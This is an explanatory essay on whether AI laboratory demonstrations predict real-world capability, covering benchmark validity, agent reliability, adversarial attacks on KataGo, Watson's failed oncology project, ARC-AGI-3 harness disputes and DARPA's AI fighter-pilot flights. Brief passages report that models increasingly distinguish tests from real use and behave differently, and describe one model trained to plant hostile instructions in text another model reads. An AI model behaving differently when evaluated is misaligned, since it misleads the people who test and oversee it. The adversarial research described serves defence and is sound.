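# Do Laboratory Demonstrations of AI Predict What It Can Do in Use? How Experts Disagree and How to Judge

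## What the dispute is about

Before people depend on an AI system, its developers usually show what it can do by entering it in a contest, running it in a simulator or scoring it on a standard set of problems. Experts then argue about whether the result will carry over to ordinary use. Some take a good result as a sign that the system is nearly ready, while others expect the system to fail once the testers no longer control the conditions.

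One such argument began in August 2020, after an AI system beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight* described experts as about evenly split on whether the tests meant anything for real air combat. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot and a director of the Humans and Autonomy Laboratory at Duke University, called the event "totally AI theater". Ian McCulloh, chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, considered that view an "oversimplification" and expected the win to spur useful research.

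An *optimist* about a demonstration takes it as evidence that the system is close to ready for use, and a *sceptic* does not. The labels describe someone's judgement of one result, so the same person can be an optimist about weather models and a sceptic about driverless cars.

### The terms

A *laboratory demonstration* is a result obtained under conditions the testers control, such as in a simulation, a contest, a benchmark or a staged trial. The dogfight was one, and so is a test drive on a route the engineers picked. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer earns credit only if it exactly matches the key.

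*Deployed capability* is what a system reliably does in ordinary use, with the human help it receives. For example, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that more people in remote centres support driverless taxis than a passenger might expect. He added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo, the leading US operator. If he is right, the deployed capability is that of the car and the remote staff together.

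*External validity* is how far a test result holds outside the test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. *Construct validity* is whether a test measures the ability it is named after. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam emphasizes subject knowledge, which language models retrieve well, over the practical skills of a lawyer. Scores can also reveal a mismatch between a test's name and what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ, a test of social bias, ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. A test can have one kind of validity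 without the other. For example, a driving exam on dry roads measures driving but gives little idea of how the driver will cope with snow.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites image classifiers that recognise a cow much more readily on grass than on a beach because they learned the background along with the animal. *Rare cases* are situations that are each uncommon but together make up much of the risk in an open environment. A self-driving car, for example, might meet a person waving traffic around an obstacle or a prankster who puts a cone on the car. Prospect magazine, setting out Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, names such situations as one reason why self-driving cars took longer than people expected. A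 shift need not involve anything rare. A tool may go wrong in an ordinary hospital because the patients are older than those in its training data.

### Four claims that people run together

When someone says an AI system "can" do a task, they may mean that it has done the task once, that it does it reliably, that it does it in an open environment, or that people have adopted it, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

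A few successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeds 55% of the time will succeed five times in a row in about one of every twenty sets of five attempts. Longer tests help, but an average score can hide whether failures are predictable. For example, two AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) might each solve half the tasks on a benchmark, one by solving the same half every time and the other by having an even chance on every task. A user can work around the first agent's failures because they always occur on the same tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure that distinguishes the two agents. They run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

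Consistency of this kind is one of four dimensions in their scheme. The others are robustness to changed conditions, the ability to tell when failure is likely, and the severity of harm from failures. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. Stronger models have come out since, so the finding is stronger evidence that reliability can lag behind accuracy than that it still does.

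An AI system that is reliable under test conditions may not be reliable in an open environment. Real tasks tend to be more complex and varied than test tasks, according to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026). They also often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives as a reason why evaluations have limited external validity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), calls the result an "evaluation gap" and gives the example of a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more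 reliable models.

How widely AI has been adopted depends on what one counts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, a faster start than the personal computer had. Most of them used it rarely, and it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists different evidence for each stage: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the wider adjustment.

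The four claims do not follow from one another. People readily adopt unreliable tools when mistakes do little harm, and a system can work well outside the laboratory for years before many people use it.

Much expert disagreement shrinks once the different claims are separated. McCulloh granted that the dogfight did not prove that algorithms were ready to replace humans in the cockpit, and Cummings called developmental work of this kind "critical". Neither denied that the AI had won, and neither thought it ready for real combat. They still disagreed about how much the win mattered, though this dispute is narrower than the word "theater" suggests. Cummings suspected that the organisers had chosen dogfighting because it was cool and relatively easy to program, and she wanted much harder tests.

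The same thing happens in arguments about AI as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and people often contrast their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because it rests on slow adoption and would stand even if capabilities kept rising fast. A forecaster can also be right about the technology without being right about its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had made forecasts in 2021 that proved "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, and Kokotajlo conceded the point.

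Careful definitions can resolve some of the dispute, but not the disagreement over AI that improves itself. *AI 2027* gives self-improvement great weight. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems, so better design cannot remove them.

### The optimists' argument

A demonstration shows that a machine can do a task, so a sceptic can no longer hold that the method will never manage it. The remaining work is engineering: more data, better sensors, lower costs, and safeguards for when something breaks. This work can be slow, but people know how to do it. Even Karpathy, who told Patel that he is "very unimpressed by demos", regards the remaining problems as tractable.

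Optimists also cite deep learning's track record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that sceptics had kept naming things deep learning would never do and had quickly been proved wrong, so "you should never bet against deep learning" (summarised by Axios (2024) in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*). Later results fit the pattern. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems had reached gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, and that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that would take a human about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then handle much longer tasks.

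This record is mainly evidence about whether a system can do a task at all. "Deep learning won't be able to do X" is a claim about possibility, and proving it wrong does not show how soon X will work on a busy road or in a hospital ward. Optimists therefore also need to argue that the old delays will not recur. In his interview with Karpathy, Patel suggested that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle unfamiliar scenes, and that today's general models already have a good deal of both. He added that serving another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy doubted that today's models provide so much of what is needed, because language models still have many gaps. He accepted the point about cost and agreed that purely digital work should adapt much faster than physical work.

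### The sceptics' argument

Sceptics begin with what tests leave out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it tends to resemble professional work. A benchmark can cover sorting legal requests by area of law because the task has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing is harder to score because it calls for strategy, on which good lawyers differ, but automating it would change the profession far more than automating the sorting.

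The largest review of the question supports them for language models. In *Measuring what Matters*, by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About one in eight took all its test items from datasets that were conveniently available, which can mislead. In the review's example, a benchmark reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. The review stops at 2024 and covers only language models, so its percentages do not apply to flight simulators or weather forecasts.

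Developers also tune their models to the test. Once a score becomes a target, they keep the changes that raise it, and some of those changes improve nothing else. This is Goodhart's law, and it can happen without any dishonesty. Test questions can also end up in the training data. Nguyen lists both problems but credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because they give researchers something definite to improve. A newer problem is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, according to Bengio and colleagues.

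The argument about rare failures matters most where errors do serious harm. Karpathy calls the road from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has its first nine, 99% is the second and 99.9% the third, and in his experience each takes about the same amount of work. A system that does a thousand tasks a day would fail a hundred times a day at the first nine and once at the third. If the job requires five nines (99.999%), an impressive demonstration may represent a fifth of the work. Because averages hide rare failures, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score, where a system that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would look perfectly good.

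Karpathy's rule is an engineer's rule of thumb, and even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it need not take the same amount of time. The nines may come faster if AI speeds up the engineering. Much also depends on whether developers can practise safely. A chess program can play itself millions of times and lose without doing harm, while developers of a self-driving car have to show that it is safe on easier roads before moving it to harder ones.

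The sceptics' position also has a weakness, because they can say of any test that it left out the hard part. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that people confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment, and that even software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". He may be right, but he relied on past examples and gave no measurement of how fast people are adopting AI now. To avoid this weakness, sceptics need to name in advance a result that would change their minds.

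### Which cases can test the two sides

Games, air combat, war, driving, medicine, weather forecasting and software work are useful fields for comparing these arguments with events. In each, experts took positions on what a public demonstration meant, and later experience gives some way to check those positions. The fields also differ in how serious an error is and how closely a test can resemble the real task, and the general arguments depend on both.

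These cases are famous, though, and famous cases are a poor sample. People tend to forget demonstrations that led nowhere. Brooks gives the example of Hyperloop, a scheme for very fast travel through tubes. Every company formed to commercialise it has shut down, and the excitement has gone. Forgetting such failures makes the optimists' case look stronger than it is. There is also a bias in the sceptics' favour, because a crash makes the news, while a tool that moves from testing to daily use without trouble gives people little to argue about.

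Larger collections can have the same problem. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. These cases are good material for studying how the gap between benchmark results and usefulness arises, but they cannot show how common it is, because cases were documented only if somebody found them worth documenting. Seven well-known fields cannot provide a reliable rate either. If demonstrations had carried over to use in five of them, that would not mean the next field had a five-in-seven chance.

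## Game-playing AI and what its victories foretold

A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people seldom argue about what the AI did. They argue about whether the program would keep winning against opponents who might try anything, including moves no sensible player would make, and whether a win suggests useful ability outside the game. As happened with Go, a program can do badly against such opponents even though its methods prove useful elsewhere.

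### Playing against all comers

Many of the strongest game programs learned by *self-play*, in which a program plays a huge number of games against itself and shifts towards whatever won. In Go programs modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural network estimates from a position which moves are promising and how likely the player is to win. A search then uses both estimates to look several moves ahead, and it usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choice and to predict the winner, which makes the next round of search stronger.

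Self-play ought to remove weaknesses too, because a trick that beats the program should turn up in its practice games and stop working. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. The proof does not cover real programs, which encounter only a tiny fraction of the possible positions in training, so the only way to find out whether they can be exploited is to let outsiders play against them.

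OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. Two games are too few to show whether a system has a weakness, so OpenAI opened it to the public from 18 to 21 April to see whether creative or unusual tactics could beat it consistently. It won nearly all of its games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) counts games that the human team abandoned as wins for the system, which is reasonable if people quit because they were losing but overstates its success if some quit because they were bored. Players also had only four days to find a weakness and share it.

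DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, played against the public for longer. It had already beaten professionals in January 2019, but only as one of the game's three races and under favourable conditions. Many people attributed those wins to inhuman speed and accuracy. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* judged this explanation mostly correct but hard to verify, because a count of actions per minute does not measure how accurate each click is or whether it matters in combat.

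DeepMind then tightened the limits. The new version saw the map through a movable camera, as people do, and Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* gives its cap as 22 actions every five seconds. It played all three races on the official European server, with what DeepMind (2019) called the "same maps and conditions as human players". It reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in a region, and PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* put it above 99.8% of players. It still could not beat the very best players, as Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI* pointed out.

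The limits improved the test's construct validity because winning now depended more on strategy and less on fast clicking. According to Vice, AlphaStar played anonymously. This made the test easier, because people who do not know they are facing a machine have no reason to look for mistakes that only a machine would make.

### How researchers beat a superhuman Go program

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such mistakes in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, since it was far better than any human and had learned in a game where the opponent is always trying to win.

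They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It started with a random network and no skill at Go. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its losses, and it trained only on its own turns, because copying KataGo's moves would not help it exploit KataGo. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. They therefore had to be able to run KataGo on any position, but they did not need to see the numbers inside the network.

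An adversary that loses every game learns slowly, so the team first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Later they also let KataGo search more before each move.

The first adversary won on something close to a technicality, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. To block the trick, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

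The second adversary exploited a real weakness in KataGo's play. It got KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was about to be captured. The adversary won more than 97% of games this way against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat any human, it lost 72% of games.

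The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A single rating for "strength at Go" cannot describe these results. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs without retraining, and human experts could use it without a computer's help, as one member of the team learned to do.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training. The new versions held up well against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, and it won 47% of games against a version from May 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then tested later versions, which had received more than twice as much of the defensive training. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, and a human expert could again repeat the attack. These results are more than two years old and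 do not describe today's program, but they show that a year or more of repairs had not fixed a known fault, even in a game with perfect information and unlimited practice.

An optimist can fairly reply that KataGo kept beating everyone who simply played Go, and that only someone with a copy of the program and a reason to search it could find the weakness. That is reassuring for a program that helps people study the game, but much less so for a system that screens payments for fraud, because fraudsters have a strong reason to look for weaknesses and can probe the system from outside even without a copy. So whether a good average result is enough depends on who will use the system and who will try to defeat it.

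### Watson and the cancer hospital

IBM's Watson is the best-known attempt to turn a game victory directly into a product. The question-answering system won a series of games on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The quiz requires wide knowledge and skill at interpreting awkwardly phrased clues, so playing it well looked much closer to professional work than playing chess or Go well.

IBM next turned to medicine. In March 2012 it signed a deal with the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop a commercial product that would analyse medical literature, according to a Forbes article quoted in Best Practice AI's *MD Anderson Cancer Center project developing automated cancer treatment recommendation system*. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted its own version. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported the public launch of this system, the Oncology Expert Advisor,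 which would analyse patients' records together with the medical literature to help doctors choose treatments, starting with leukaemia.

Three years later no doctor was using it in the clinic. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the University of Texas audit, which found that as of September 2016 the system had also not been piloted outside MD Anderson. The audit also found that IBM had ended its support. The project had cost about $62 million, of which $39 million went to IBM and $23 million to the consultancy PwC.

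This story is only limited evidence that skill at a quiz does not carry over to medicine, though people often tell it as proof. The auditors examined how the hospital had managed the project, not whether the system's advice was any good, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. IBM called the pilot "a success" that the hospital could probably have taken forward, though IBM had an obvious interest in saying so. Some of the recorded causes have nothing to do with AI. CIO reported that almost all of the money had been committed without board approval. The hospital had also moved to a new patient records system, and nobody had updated the advisor to work with it, so it could not use current patients' data, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM* (2017).

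The case shows that more than four years of work produced no deployed capability, though it cannot show how good Watson's advice was. Nobody could have foreseen this failure from the quiz, because a *Jeopardy!* clue arrives complete and has one agreed answer, whereas a patient's record is scattered over several computer systems, specialists may disagree about the treatment, and the result may take months to appear. Anyone who predicted success from the quiz was assuming that dealing with these difficulties would be easy or that someone else would do it.

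### What did grow out of games

The methods behind game-playing AI have a much better record than that product. In 2022 DeepMind presented AlphaTensor, a descendant of AlphaZero that treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game. Each move is a step in a possible procedure, and the program wins by finishing in fewer steps. For 4×4 grids of zeros and ones, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, it found a procedure that needs 47 multiplications, compared with 49 for the previous best, from 1969. A year later another descendant, AlphaDev, found faster routines for sorting short lists, and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

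Here the gap between demonstration and use was small for two reasons, neither of which applies in oncology. The program could check exactly, and with little computation, whether a procedure gave the right answer, just as it can check who won a game. And once the procedure was correct, people could use it without having to trust the AI that found it.

Self-play has also spread to problems that only partly resemble games. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that when one language model was trained to attack another, for instance by inserting hostile instructions into material the defending model reads, the defending model grew steadily more robust on tests not used in training. People have also learned from game programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after seeing unconventional moves played by superhuman programs.

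This suggests that a method that wins games has a good chance of working on a problem that someone can restate as a game, with legal moves and an exact score, though a win at Go does not predict any particular use. Much of the argument about whether a game "generalises" is about how many valuable problems can be restated this way.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar games

The programs described so far had all practised the game they were playing, or something close to it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, removes that advantage by making the player discover the rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AI receives a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, with no instructions, no stated goal and no points along the way. It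 has to act, see what changes and work out what counts as winning.

The score compares the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline, and 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This baseline is fairly demanding because it excludes people who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

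When the benchmark launched, the best frontier model scored 0.51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra raised those scores to 70.3% and 100% in November.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
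| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns show the same model run with different harnesses. A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and determines what information the model keeps between turns. OpenAI had complained in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. As the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

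OpenAI argues that its customers use these settings, so a test without them measures a product that nobody has. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings open to every customer. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also holds that a future AGI, an AI able to learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to pass on the standard setup.

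Critics give the lower number more weight. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had declared the "AGI era" based on a score of 99.9% when the benchmark's own software produced 62.7%. The objection has some merit as a complaint about publicity, but the adapted score seems the better guide to use, because people use the model together with its memory. The foundation's figures also support OpenAI's explanation of the gap. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, while on the standard setup its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The standard setup was apparently harder mostly because the model had to keep good notes.

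Comparisons between models are less reliable. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* reverses the order, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match those from the adapted runs. A harness can also do far more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. With that help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games, up from 13.3% on the standard setup.

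The sceptics underestimated the speed of progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's January report, held that AI reasoning was still limited to what a model's knowledge covered. Before the launch, the foundation also expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could solve. On the adapted setup, however, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that Chollet conceded progress had been twice as fast as predicted and moved his forecast for AGI closer.

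It is much less clear how well the result predicts what the model can do outside the games. ARC Prize itself declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Other tests gave conflicting measures of how big an advance the model was. Pixel Magazine noted that it ranked first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, but scored 61 points on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of knowledge, coding and reading, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for learning unfamiliar games had meanwhile risen from 7.8% to 62.7%.

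In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that most early user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative. He found the model able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wanted. These impressions come from the first days after release, and unhappy users tend to be more vocal. Still, the complaint about misreading users is surprising, because the model had a perfect score on a test of inferring unstated goals. One possible explanation is that a puzzle game has a single hidden goal and confirms when the player reaches it, whereas a person's request may have several readings, and the person may notice only later that the model chose the wrong one.

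The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for deep learning, expected this sort of trouble. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the September model impressive and welcomed its building of explicit symbolic models of each game, an approach he had urged on the field for years. He thought the main unknown was how robust that ability is, and he predicted "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Almost any outcome would fit that prediction. His bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage is more specific. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks for AI to attempt, and in September 2026 Marcus knew of no system that had done any of them.

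## AI fighter pilots, from simulation to flight

The simulated dogfight that divided experts in August 2020 was a kind of game, with fixed rules and a score. DARPA held the contest, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to prepare for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a larger programme that would test AI pilots in simulation, then on small drones and finally on full-size jets such as the F-16. The flights that followed provide a check on what the experts said about the 5–0 result.

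### How the AI won

DARPA picked eight teams, ranging from a university research institute and several small companies to Lockheed Martin, and gave them just under eleven months. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the event from the organisers' side in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, built the simulated arena, ran the event and supplied practice opponents. The simplest opponent flew straight and level at a fixed speed, and the best had learned by self-play.

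The fights took place in JSBSim, open-source software that calculates how an aircraft responds to its controls. Lockheed's team, which came second, explained the rules in Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. The AI set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. Each aircraft had a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose, in place of simulated bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside its opponent's cone at a distance *d* of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was (3000 − *d*)/2500, which is 1 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 0 at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet, and a fight that reached five minutes was a draw.

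The strongest agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earn more. Damage alone was a poor reward at first, because an agent that flies at random almost never gets its opponent into such a narrow cone. Lockheed's engineers therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the other aircraft. They trained three styles of flying, plus a network that chose among them ten times a second. One style tried to get behind the opponent, in a position where the opponent could not shake it off. The other two earned reward for pointing at the opponent from any direction, so they learned to attack head-on as well as from behind.

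Heron Systems, a small contractor, won the tournament with aggressive and very accurate attacks from the front. Its agent then beat "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, in all five of their fights, which started from neutral positions. The agent mostly won at the merge, when the two aircraft first pass each other. Banger survived the early merges only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight. Lockheed's agent, which Heron's had beaten easily, also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, so the result did not depend on one exceptional program.

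### What the simulator left out

The AI's biggest advantage was perfect information about its opponent. According to Pope and colleagues, the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation and health, with no sensor noise. DeMay and colleagues themselves listed "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features. In a real fight, a pilot has to work these things out from radar, infrared sensors and eyesight while the enemy hides, jams the radar or releases decoys. Perfect information helped most with the winning tactic, a shot at the merge, because that shot depends on knowing exactly where the other aircraft is.

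The organisers tried to give Banger the same information. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the target's distance, relative altitude and closing speed, and an enlarged image of the enemy aircraft. But Banger had to read these displays while fighting, whereas the agent received the numbers directly. The headset also could not reproduce the forces of a hard turn, which spared Banger the strain but removed physical cues that a pilot would have in a real cockpit.

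The scoring made head-on attacks safer than they are in real flight, where a collision can kill both crews. Of the rewards that Lockheed's team described, the only penalty for flying too close applied when the agent was behind its opponent. The simulated gun also hit whatever the nose pointed at, which favours precise aim, a strength of software. The fights involved no missiles and no other aircraft, so neither side had to identify the enemy among several targets.

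The contest had reasonable construct validity as a test of close-range flying and aiming with full information, but much less as a test of air combat.

### What the experts made of it

Missy Cummings, who has made similar criticisms of self-driving cars, objected partly that dogfighting was relatively easy to program, and FedScoop noted that DARPA had admitted this. Lockheed's team gave another reason for choosing dogfighting, saying that pilots have to master these basic manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions, such as escorting other aircraft or suppressing air defences. Both reasons make dogfighting a sensible place to begin, but there was a dispute over how much credit to give for completing it.

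Ian McCulloh, who called the "theater" view an oversimplification, said pairing machines with people could have significant benefits. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, applauded the effort and thought China's plans for AI made fast progress more urgent. He also warned against overhyping the contest and urged the United States, Russia and China to talk more about AI in war. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force colonel who managed ACE, said the trials were meant to increase trust in AI, whether the human or the machine won.

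None of the four gave FedScoop a date by which events should prove them right. The US defence secretary, however, expected AI to fly in dogfight tests by 2024, according to a September 2020 Breaking Defense headline that DeMay and colleagues cite. Later flights can also test the critics' objections that the task was too easy, that the AI had information no real pilot gets, and that success in a simulator was mostly for show.

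### From the simulator to a real F-16

The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the loss of performance when a system trained in simulation runs on real equipment. A simulator only approximates real conditions such as gusts, sensor noise and the slight delay in controls. Reinforcement learning can widen the gap, because an agent keeps any behaviour that earns reward, including tricks that only work because of a flaw in the simulator.

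Small errors can also build up, as Lockheed's engineers found in simulation. When they moved a trained agent to a different type of graphics processor, its outputs changed by about a millionth, probably because the two chips rounded numbers differently. These differences were far smaller than the disturbances a real aircraft faces, but at 50 decisions a second they sometimes grew enough to reverse the result of a fight. The agent was not necessarily worse on the new chip, but the engineers could no longer rely on a fight going as it had in training. They solved the problem by cutting the agent's inputs to six decimal places and its outputs to two.

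One remedy is *domain randomisation*, training an agent in many slightly different versions of a simulator so that it cannot depend on the quirks of any one. Pope and colleagues listed this as future work, along with giving the agent incomplete or estimated information about its opponent.

AI agents from ACE first flew a real jet in December 2022, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The X-62A also let the team skip the planned stage with small drones, which saved a year or more. Agents from four organisations took turns flying the jet against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's new manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He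 did not say what the differences were, so outsiders cannot tell how large they were.

These flights are strong evidence that the contest was more than a show. Software from the same programme was controlling a full-size fighter 28 months after the finals.

In 2023 the X-62A flew against F-16s with human pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. A sceptic can take this as a sign of how much work remains after simulation, and an optimist can point out that the team did it in less than a year. The figure is weak evidence for either view, because what an agent learns is stored in the numbers of a neural network, and many of the changed lines may have belonged to the safety checks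 and connections around that network.

The pilots built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. The safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights, which is good evidence that it could fly aggressively without breaking the safety rules.

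The flights are much weaker evidence about who would win. The announcement named no winner, so the public cannot tell whether the 5–0 result carried over to real aircraft. The aircraft also did not get as close to each other as the distances at which the simulated gun was most effective. Under the contest's scoring formula, a shot from 2,000 feet does two fifths as much damage per second as one from 500 feet.

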